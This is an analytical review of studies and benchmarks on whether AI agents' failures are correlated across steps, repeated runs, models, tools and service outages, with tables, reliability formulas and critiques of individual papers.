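*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzes runs of agents with real tools from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempt 108 tasks three times each. It selects the 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs in which the model both succeeded and failed at the task. Comparing a success with a failure within a pair removes any difference in the model's ability or the task's difficulty.

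To measure detours, Lee defines a task's usual path as the tools that more than half of its successful runs used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being examined. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the path, divided by the number of tools that appear in either. If the path has four tools and a run uses three of them and one other, its adherence is 3/5, or 0.6. On average, successful runs scored 0.06 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task.

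The gap was indistinguishable from zero through the first half of the runs and became clear only near the end. Lee sees this as a sign that agents drift gradually from the usual path and that no single early choice decides the outcome. But failure may also cause low adherence. For example, a refund agent that never identifies the order will never call the payment service, so its run lacks a tool from the usual path because it failed. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both low adherence and failure.

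Lee then compared 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls. After a call to a tool outside the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, against a baseline rate of 18.1%. Because the comparison is between calls in the same run, the increase isn't simply due to some runs using unusual tools throughout.

This is strong evidence that detours cluster, but a detour isn't necessarily an error. The link was nearly as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points). Tool calls also cluster for reasons other than error. For example, an agent that opens a PDF reader to check a returns policy will probably call it again for the next page. At most, the four-point difference between failed and successful runs might reflect one error making another more likely.

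### Success rates on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, producing 23,392 completed runs. In the basic set-up, the mean success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

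Khanal and colleagues compare this decline with a geometric prediction, which treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which gives a predicted rate of 33% on long ones, but its actual rate was 22.2%. Mistral Nemo's predicted rate on medium tasks was 28.6%, and its actual rate was 12.1%. They interpret such shortfalls as a sign that errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

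Those two cases aren't typical. The table applies the same arithmetic to all ten models, using the success rates that Khanal and colleagues published.

| Model | Short | Medium: predicted | Medium: observed | Long: predicted | Long: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
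| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and Qwen3 30B was one of the two that did worse. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, which is up to ten points for a single success rate. As a group, the models did slightly better on long tasks than the formula predicts, with a mean success rate of 50.5% against a mean prediction of 45.6%. Raising the mean short-task rate of 76.3% to the fourth power gives a prediction of 34%, which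 is too low because it averages the models' rates before multiplying.

This doesn't show whether errors are independent or correlated, because each group contains different tasks. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 37.4% of long tasks and 54.5% of very long ones, so the groups differ in more than length. Human working time is also a poor guide to the number of actions. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas software tasks of similar duration need 15 to 25. Their example of a short document task takes three to five steps, so counting a long document task as four short ones overstates the number of steps.

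Even a consistent shortfall would not have supported the paper's conclusion, because positive association makes an error-free run more likely than the product of the per-action success rates. The paper's appendix derives the opposite, a ceiling on the success rate that falls as the correlation rises. That ceiling is wrong. If 20 steps each fail 5% of the time and always fail together, 95% of runs succeed, but the formula gives a maximum of 0.004%.

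Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that end before the agent finishes the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of these runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The increase could mean that long tasks have harder beginnings, and it doesn't show what happens after a first error.

The paper's measure of "meltdown" doesn't detect spreading errors well either. It flags a run when an agent uses at least four different tools in five consecutive calls and the mix is more varied than before. Reading a file, searching, editing and running a test would be enough, while an agent stuck calling one tool over and over would never trigger it. This may explain the surprising finding that two of the strongest models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13% of very long tasks.

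### Noticing and undoing errors

An error that makes later errors more likely lowers the success rate only if the agent could otherwise have recovered, so the size of the drop depends on how well agents notice and undo their mistakes.

An agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it. In the fault-injection experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, agents were better at noticing explicit error messages than plausible wrong values. In about 47% of the error events that Lee examined, the agent called the same failed tool again, and it did so about as often in runs that eventually succeeded as in runs that failed. Calling the tool again helps if the service was briefly down, but not if the agent is sending amounts in euros to a service that expects cents.

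Telling a model to check its own work has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks were so long that the models filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, because it left fewer old mistakes in the context. That is safe when only the last total matters, but a refund agent might lose the message in which the customer asked for store credit.

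Serval tried supplying the correct value from outside. With a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs with a planted error were right again within two steps. In a second test with the irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs lost count without reminders and none did with them. When meaningless text of the same length replaced the reminders, 19 of 20 runs lost count. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later relapsed, five never recovered, and one was right only briefly. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge.

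Serval's reminders came from a test program that had the correct answer. A refund agent's database is a similar source for some facts. The agent's software could fetch the order number and amount again just before each payment, instead of relying on what the agent wrote 15 actions earlier. But a database can't supply judgments, such as whether the customer's photograph shows real damage.

An agent's own notes are a weaker substitute. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a scratchpad whose contents reappeared on every turn. On long and very long tasks, it did not raise the average partial-credit score of any of the ten models, and it lowered the scores of six. They attribute this to the extra calls and text, but a wrong note would also reappear on every turn, like the inflated count in Serval's ledger.

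The remaining option is to start again. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not test this in an experiment, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would stay as close to the usual path as successful ones do. A restart also clears only the agent's history, so if the first attempt has already paid the customer, the second may pay them again.

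## Do the same inputs fail again and again?

Inputs that fail once usually fail again. When an agent attempts the same task several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail far more often than they would if every attempt at every task had the same chance of success. Restarting a failed run therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests. All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, because people rarely repeat a real task, such as a customer's refund, enough times to measure this.

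### How often repeated runs agree

METR, a research non-profit, times professional engineers on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's public results for 26 language models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent runs would agree in only about 60% of cases.

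To get the 60%, they fitted a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a person. They then calculated how often runs would agree if each one succeeded independently with that chance. Where the curve gives 50%, for example, all five runs would agree only 6% of the time.

The gap can arise even if no run influences the next. Suppose a model always solves one hour-long task and never solves another. The curve depends only on human time, so it gives the model a 50% chance on both tasks and predicts mostly mixed results across repeated runs, yet every run of a given task has the same result. Nguyen and Fithian assume that runs are independent once the model's true success rate on the task is fixed. Under that assumption, the whole gap comes from differences in success rate that human time doesn't capture.

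Some of those differences affect every model, because a task is harder than its length suggests. Others affect only one model, which happens to be good or bad at that task. Nguyen and Fithian don't say how the 23 points divide between the two, but they fit a statistical model with room for both:

log-odds of success = ability of the AI model − β × difficulty of the task

difficulty = f(human time) + family effect + task effect

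The constant β sets how strongly difficulty matters, and f is a curve that never falls as human time rises. The family effect is shared by all tasks in one of 79 families of related tasks, and the task effect applies to a single task. Both make a task harder or easier for every AI model. Each AI model's success rate on each task follows a beta distribution around the predicted rate, with an intraclass correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, ability and difficulty fully explain the success rate. If ρ is positive, repeated runs agree more often than even a correct estimate of difficulty would predict.

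The paper gives no fitted value for ρ. The full model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the original curve on all 12 measures, but so did a simpler version with the flexible f and no correlation. The improvement is therefore evidence for a curved relationship with human time, but it provides little evidence about ρ.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers, measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. The best model tested, gpt-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of runs on 115 retail tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row was just under 25%. The paper presents this drop as a sign of inconsistency, but the chance would have fallen to about 2% (0.612⁸) if every run on every task had a 61.2% chance of success. The agent was therefore erratic on some tasks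 and dependable on others.

The pattern is sharper in current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 runs per task. Every run started from the same database and passed only if the agent made exactly the required changes (a few tasks also had checks on the final message). The table shows the seven models with the highest success rates, excluding those the researchers trained.

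| Model | Success rate | Tasks always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 0.47 |
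| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 0.47 |

If each model's chance of success were the same on every task, we would not expect any of them to pass even one of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs. The last column gives the estimated intraclass correlation of runs grouped by task. We calculated it by using the published standard errors to find the variance in success rates between tasks, subtracting the variance that 20 independent runs would produce anyway, and dividing by p(1 − p).

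GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same success rate, but Astra's results are nearly settled by the choice of task while Kimi K3's are mixed on four tasks out of five. (The counts are a safer guide than the pass^20 figures in the paper, which mostly come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power and are therefore too high.)

Li and colleagues left the usual random sampling on for nearly all of the models, and the simulated customer's replies also varied from run to run, so the agreement between runs isn't just a result of switching off the model's randomness.

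Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests covered 15 models, did turn sampling off where they could. They ran each task five times, using general-assistant questions from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. If a share p̂ of an agent's runs on a task succeed, they score its consistency on that task as

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task's score is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average scores currently range from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the highest average succeeds 79% of the time. To average 0.87, all five of its runs must have agreed on between 80% and 86% of tasks. If the runs were independent and had a 79% chance of success on every task, all five would agree on 31% of tasks.

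Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low, which is fair by the standard of an aircraft control system, but it is high compared with what independent failures would produce. Scores in the first version of their paper were lower partly because a mistake in the formula gave a task zero unless all of its runs agreed.

### Always failing and sometimes failing

An agent can score high for consistency even if it usually fails. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 17% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistency, because it fails the same tasks repeatedly. For a developer, it matters much more whether failures fall on tasks the agent never completes or on tasks it sometimes completes.

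In Li and colleagues' counts, GPT-6 Astra fails 41.7% of its runs, and the 147 tasks it never passed make up 29% of the benchmark, so roughly 70% of its failures are on those tasks. The equivalent share is about 62% for Claude Opus 5 and only 14% for Kimi K3. With an infallible checker and a fresh database for each attempt, Kimi K3 would complete 94% of the tasks in 20 attempts, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5 and 71% for Astra. Without a checker, a business might still prefer Opus or Astra, provided it could recognise the requests they always get right.

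Retries can help with tasks that fail only sometimes, but the benchmark makes them look easier than they are. Software has to detect that a run has failed before it can start another. In 67% of almost 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, the agent made at least one change to the database, received no explicit error in the last tool response, and ended with a normal closing message. The agent or its monitoring software would have had little reason to try again. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent also left an extra, unwanted change behind. The benchmark wipes such changes before the next run, but a real second attempt would start with them still in place.

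Taking a majority vote among several runs doesn't require a checker, but it helps only on tasks the agent usually gets right. If failed runs all produce the same wrong result, a vote among five runs raises a 70% success rate on a task to 84%, but lowers a 30% success rate to 16%.

When a task always fails, the developer can give the agent a missing tool, rewrite an unclear policy, change the model or hand such requests to a person. All four fixes require knowing which tasks always fail, and 20 runs per task are enough only for a rough classification. A task with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of failing all 20. An agent that passes a task 20 times in a row might still have a failure rate of almost 14% on it, by the usual 95% confidence limit. The "always passed" column is therefore not sufficient reason to remove human review from those tasks.

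Some tasks always fail because the test is wrong. While building the retail part of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran every task more than 40 times with gpt-4-turbo and inspected those with few or no successes. They later found that four of 40 failures by gpt-4o still came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. The airline tasks were much worse. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and others that found errors in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the flawed tasks, success rates rose substantially but consistency did not reliably improve. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent can give the right answer every time and be marked wrong every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

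Broken tests can't explain most of Astra's 147 persistent failures. Under the same rules and with the same tools, Kimi K3 failed all 20 runs on only 31 tasks in the whole benchmark, so it must have passed at least 116 of those 147 tasks at least once.

### What makes an input likely to fail

Task length, measured by how long a person takes, predicts failure across METR's whole range, from seconds to many hours, but it is a poor guide within part of that range. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, so an agent is about as likely to fail a two-minute task as a 30-minute one. They also point to studies of video understanding and general office work in which human time predicted success weakly.

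The number of actions is no better at predicting which business requests fail. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a retail request takes 4.4 actions on average and a car-insurance request takes 4.7, but the 14 models on the main leaderboard, again excluding those the researchers trained, averaged 59% on retail and 33% on insurance. Hotel and travel bookings take 8.8 actions and have the longest policy document, at almost 3,700 words, yet the models did better on them (40%) than on insurance. The researchers suggest that models are more familiar with ordinary shopping procedures, which may be right, but they didn't test it.

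Individual models' success rates can vary far more between domains than these averages do. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of retail runs and 8% of insurance runs. A company that used its success rate on refunds to predict its success rate on claims would have been far too optimistic, even if it had measured the refund rate perfectly.

Requests that contain several demands are harder for agents. Yao and colleagues found that success on retail tasks fell as the number of required database changes rose. Of the 36 failures they blamed on the agent, 19% came from incomplete handling of such requests. In one case, a customer wanted the address corrected on all of their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. Another 55% came from wrong details in a tool call or in a message to the customer, and 25% came from misunderstood rules.

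Unusual rules seem to matter too. When the researchers removed the policy document from gpt-4o's instructions, its success rate fell by 22.4 points on airline tasks, where baggage allowances depend on membership tier and cabin class, but by only 4.4 points on retail tasks, where common sense was nearly enough. Other differences between the two sets of tasks may have contributed to the gap.

Missing information is important, but there is little evidence on its effect. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, the customer may leave facts out of the opening message and supply them only when the agent asks. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of a missing detail, which would require removing that detail from a request and keeping everything else the same.

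Missing information can make an agent's results vary. When the agent asks for a missing detail, the language model playing the customer may invent one. Two other models checked 19,390 of the simulated customer's replies and flagged 6.3% for contradictions or for unsupported claims that could matter to the task. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they examined, so the true rate may be nearer 3%. Even so, an agent can fail one run because the simulated customer misled it and pass the next, and the benchmark counts that as the agent's inconsistency.

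### Changing the wording and the format

Comparing existing tasks can't separate the effect of wording from that of difficulty, because a badly worded request may also be hard. Rabanser and colleagues changed the wording and tried to keep the difficulty fixed. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, so that "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". In a separate test, they kept the request the same and changed the format of the tools and data, for instance by renaming parameters or writing dates differently. The robustness score is the success rate with the change divided by the success rate without it, capped at 1.

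On Princeton's tracker, 13 of the 15 agents lost more from changed wording than from changed formats. Scores for changed wording range from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87, while scores for changed formats range from 0.82 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. At the median wording score, an agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time would drop to about 70%. Injected tool faults, such as timeouts and error responses, did less harm than either change, and eight agents lost nothing measurable from them.

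Oddly, agents cope with a renamed parameter but have trouble with a rephrased request. This may be because some paraphrases weren't equivalent. If GPT-4o dropped a detail or softened a condition, the agent faced a different task, and the test measured the effect of missing information as well as wording. A program made the format changes, so they were less likely to lose anything. The tests were also of only medium intensity, so they don't show that agents can handle a complete redesign of an internal system.

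Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation between the difficulty of GAIA questions and any of the robustness scores, including the one for paraphrasing. This suggests that a tester who checks only hard requests will miss wording problems.

The scores are averages, so they don't show how many tasks changed outcome. A score of 0.9 could mean that a tenth of the formerly successful tasks now fail and nothing else changed, or that a fifth now fail while some formerly failing tasks succeed. In the second case, the wording of a request determines the outcome much more often than the score suggests.

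Sensitivity to wording also affects what agreement between repeated runs means. Li and colleagues open every run of a task with the same message. If an agent fails whenever a refund request begins with a complaint about the courier, all 20 runs of a task that opens this way will fail, and the task will look impossible. Real customers with the same problem would word it differently, and some would get their refund. The estimates of ρ in the table therefore apply to repeated identical messages, and ρ is probably lower for a type of request that customers word in their own way.

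### Do different models fail on the same inputs?

If an agent always fails on a request, a developer might send the request to a second model or have several models vote. Both plans work best if the models fail on different inputs. There is good evidence that models answering questions often fail on the same questions. The evidence for agents with tools is more encouraging but much more limited.

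*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. On 160 of the questions, every model was wrong. If the models failed independently and each was wrong 80% of the time, all 37 would be wrong on only about three questions. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. Agreement this strong may mean that the answer key is wrong for some of these questions.

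A faulty answer key is a less plausible explanation for the results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared pairs of models from two much larger collections, one of 349 models and one of 71. When both models in a pair were wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was especially high between models built on one another, but also between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection and gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, so replacing a weak second model with a strong one may reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

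These studies concern two kinds of shared failure, which matter for different remedies. Voting fails when models choose the *same wrong answer*, because that answer then collects votes. A fallback model fails when it gets the *same inputs* wrong as the first model, even if its answers differ. For example, two models could fail on exactly the same refund requests, one paying too much and the other too little, and voting would at least reveal the disagreement.

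In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not reliably select its answer. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were independent and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions.

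Software engineers saw programs fail on the same inputs long before language models existed. Safety-critical systems sometimes run several programs written by separate teams, on the theory that the teams will make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this theory with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Over a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The students had worked separately, but they were solving the same problem, and some inputs were hard for anyone to handle correctly.

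The agent benchmarks suggest that a fallback can still be worth having. Kimi K3 passed at least 116 of the tasks that Astra never passed, and it must have passed at least 75 of the 106 that Claude Opus 5 never passed. It may have passed some of them only once in 20 runs, though, so these counts don't show how often it would succeed.

Suppose a company uses Claude Opus 5 first and Kimi K3 whenever Opus fails, with a perfect checker and the database reset between attempts. If the failures were independent, both models would fail 0.335 × 0.426, or 14%, of the time, for a success rate of 86%. If the failures had a correlation of 0.5, both would fail 26% of the time and the success rate would be 74%. Opus alone succeeds 66.5% of the time, so the fallback would still help, but by less than half as much as the independent estimate. A tester can run both models on the same tasks and count how often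 both fail, rather than guess the correlation.

Another option is to choose the model before the run starts, which requires no checker and no second agent to repair the first one's work. Li and colleagues report that Kimi K3 did best on retail tasks, GPT-5.4 on bookings, and Claude Opus 5 on insurance, banking support and consulting support. Sending each request to the best model for its field would give an average success rate of about 70.5%, four percentage points above Opus alone. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours models that were lucky.

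## Do failures gather on particular tools and in particular periods?

Agents' failures gather on particular tools and in particular periods. In benchmarks, agents misuse some tools far more often than others. Outages and faulty updates at AI providers cause errors in bursts. But few studies check whether failures on the same tool or on the same day occur together more often than chance would predict. One direct test, on METR's data, found no sign that runs launched together were more likely to have the same outcome, though it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evidence on tools comes from benchmarks and simulations, while some of the evidence on periods comes from deployment.

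### Common-cause failure

Suppose the payment service is down 2% of the time and a refund agent calls it 20 times in one task. If the calls failed independently, all 20 would succeed in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of tasks. But outages often last longer than a refund task. If every task falls either wholly inside an outage or wholly outside one, all 20 calls succeed in 98% of tasks.

The same outage makes retries much less useful. Suppose 2% of tasks fail and the agent makes three attempts within minutes of each other. An outage that causes the first attempt to fail will usually cause the other two to fail as well, so all three fail about 2% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail 0.02³ of the time, or 8 times in a million.

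Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault disables several components at once. They worry about it most in systems with backups, such as a power station whose three emergency pumps stand in the same basement, where one flood can stop them all. A simple way to allow for it is the beta-factor model (unrelated to the beta distribution). It assumes that a share β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables every component, and that the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability Q, then

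P(all m components fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ᵐ

Adding backups quickly shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first. For tasks that need every call to work, the model gives

P(all n calls succeed) ≈ (1 − βQ) × (1 − (1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The table applies both formulas to a service whose calls fail 2% of the time.

| β | 20 calls: all succeed | 3 attempts at one call: all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.0008% |
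| 0.1 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 1% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% |

With β at 0.1, the chance that 20 calls all succeed barely changes, but three failures in a row become about 250 times more likely. A developer who overlooks a small shared cause will therefore greatly overestimate how often retries work, while only slightly underestimating how often long tasks succeed.

The share of tasks that run into an outage depends on how long each outage lasts, as well as on total downtime. Suppose the agent makes its 20 calls over ten minutes, and outages begin at random. If the 2% of downtime comes in hour-long outages, about 2.3% of tasks run into one. If the same 2% comes in one-minute outages, about 20% of tasks do, because there are many more outages. A developer can't tell from an uptime figure alone which of these to expect.

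### Failure rates by tool

Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, counted failures by tool and by type in a simulated accounting task. Three cooperating agents had to read an invoice, look it up in a database and update the record. Half of the 1,980 synthetic cases also required a text-recognition tool to read an image. There were four types of failure: the agent didn't make a valid call, it passed the wrong arguments, the tool returned an error, or the tool returned a result that derailed the task.

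The table shows where the open models failed in the 990 cases without images.

| Model | Failed at database query | Failed at database update |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.8% | 0% |
| Functionary 8B | 81.8% | 11.1% |
| Functionary 70B | 20.1% | 13.3% |

The weaker models each failed mostly on one tool, but which tool it was varied by model. The smallest Qwen model usually completed the query and failed at the update, while the 7B model did the reverse. The database itself rarely caused the failures. Huang and colleagues inspected 200 failures by three of the weakest models. In about 68% of them, the agent had answered in prose instead of calling the tool, and in the rest it had written an invalid call.

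Larger models generally did better. Across all 1,980 cases, the Qwen models succeeded 13.9% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 57.3% at 7 billion, 96.6% at 14 billion and 100% at 32 billion, but 95.1% at 72 billion. GPT-4.1 succeeded in every case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 44 cases, and in 38 of those it passed the wrong arguments to the update tool. These models are now old, so their success rates matter less than how unevenly the failures were distributed.

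Two other benchmarks found smaller differences between tools. In *Agent Seer* (2026), 7% of the records for Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, scored below 0.5, compared with 5% for file handling, 1% for the Redis database and none for four other tools. Git's calls have complicated parameters, which agents often filled in wrongly. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which sets investment-banking tasks, the tool for searching US company filings returned errors on 5.2% of calls, the highest rate among the specialist tools. An agent has to collect a series of identification numbers before it can request a filing. Error rates varied at least as much between models, from 2.3% of calls for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

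Unequal failure rates make outcomes cluster only if tasks differ in the tools they use. In the earlier example, half of each task's 20 actions succeeded 99% of the time and half 91%, and about 35% of tasks had no failures. Suppose those rates belong to two tools, and half of the tasks make all 20 calls to the more reliable tool while the other half use only the less reliable one. About 48% of tasks then have no failures, because the failures fall on fewer tasks.

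A high tool error rate also doesn't necessarily mean a high task failure rate. In *BankerToolBench*, agents recovered from most tool errors within the same run. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar tool error rates in successful and failed tasks on ServiceNow, a system for running business processes. But these studies count only errors that the tool reported. If a refund agent pays the wrong customer, the tool returns a normal confirmation and the call counts as a success.

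### Lists of failure types

Many studies sort agents' failures into types, which helps in deciding what to repair but isn't evidence that failures are statistically dependent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* merged more than 60 named error categories from 27 papers into six "failure clusters", one of which covers tool calls and their parameters. Each cluster groups similar errors, which may have occurred in different runs, and the survey doesn't test whether one error makes another more likely.

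The shares in such lists also depend heavily on definitions. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) classed 36.7% of about 6,900 failures by 20 models as tool-related and the rest as failures of understanding or reasoning. *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal*, a report by the agent software vendor Aident AI, cites a review that attributed 77.5% of failed runs on Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench to tool use, including failed lookups and tool errors that the agent never recovered from. The tasks differ too, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

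Some lists of failures don't show which tools fail most often. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), faulty commands or scripts caused 53.3% of failed calls to command-line tools, and missing files or other resources caused 59.5% of failed calls to file tools. These are shares of each tool's failures, so a tool that almost never fails could have the same breakdown as one that fails constantly.

To test for dependence, a researcher needs a record of which calls failed in which run. That record would show whether a call to the payment service is more likely than average to fail after an earlier call to it has failed. Huang and colleagues counted each failed case only once, so their counts can't be used for this test.

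### Calls that take effect but return an error

A fault in a tool can lead an agent to make a second error. Suppose the payment service sends a refund but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, it refunds the customer twice.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated faults of this kind in two short office tasks. One was to create a customer account, activate it and send one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. Some calls took effect but timed out, some did only part of their work, and some conflicted with another change. Some updates also took a while to become visible. The chance of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%, depending on the fault level.

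One version of the agent retried after any error. The other had extra software that first checked whether the call had taken effect. The software also attached an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise and ignore a repeated request. Both versions used Gemini Flash-Lite and ran 25 times at each fault level on each task.

At the highest fault level, checking first cut the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. At the lowest fault level, it cut the share from 20% to zero on the customer task and from 32% to zero on the invoice task. Checking first also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100% at the highest fault level. Success on the invoice task hardly changed because it was already at least 96% without the check.

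Those success rates are lenient. The paper's formal success condition for the customer task covers the account's status and activation time, but not the number of messages sent. At the highest fault level, 64% of the retrying agent's runs on this task succeeded and 72% contained a duplicate, so at least 36% succeeded despite containing a duplicate. The comparison also favors the check, because the researchers told the retrying agent to retry without looking and to leave out idempotency keys. A typical agent might be more careful.

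In a separate experiment, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for one that checked and retried if necessary, and 58% for one that retried blindly. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the check. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that each retry also gives the tool another chance to fail.

The simulated faults hit calls at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well checking works during an outage. If the refund agent has to check with the payment service whether the payment went through, the check will fail along with the payment. It is then safer to stop and check again later than to send the money again.

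### Outages and faulty updates

Faults at the company that runs the model can affect many agents at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve its Claude models. One of them, starting on 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, which peaked at 16% two days later.

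These errors didn't fall evenly on users, because once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests during the worst hour. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, only 3% of runs would avoid the wrong servers entirely, compared with 84% if the first server handled every later request in the run. The real share must lie somewhere between, and Anthropic doesn't report it. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

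Of the other two bugs, one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options. Anthropic says the complaints looked like random, inconsistent degradation because each bug affected different models and platforms at different rates. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A tester who looked only at the average success rate could also have missed it, especially in the first weeks, when few requests were misrouted.

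A similar episode in 2026 came from the software around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes to Claude Code, each affecting a different part of its traffic on its own schedule. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

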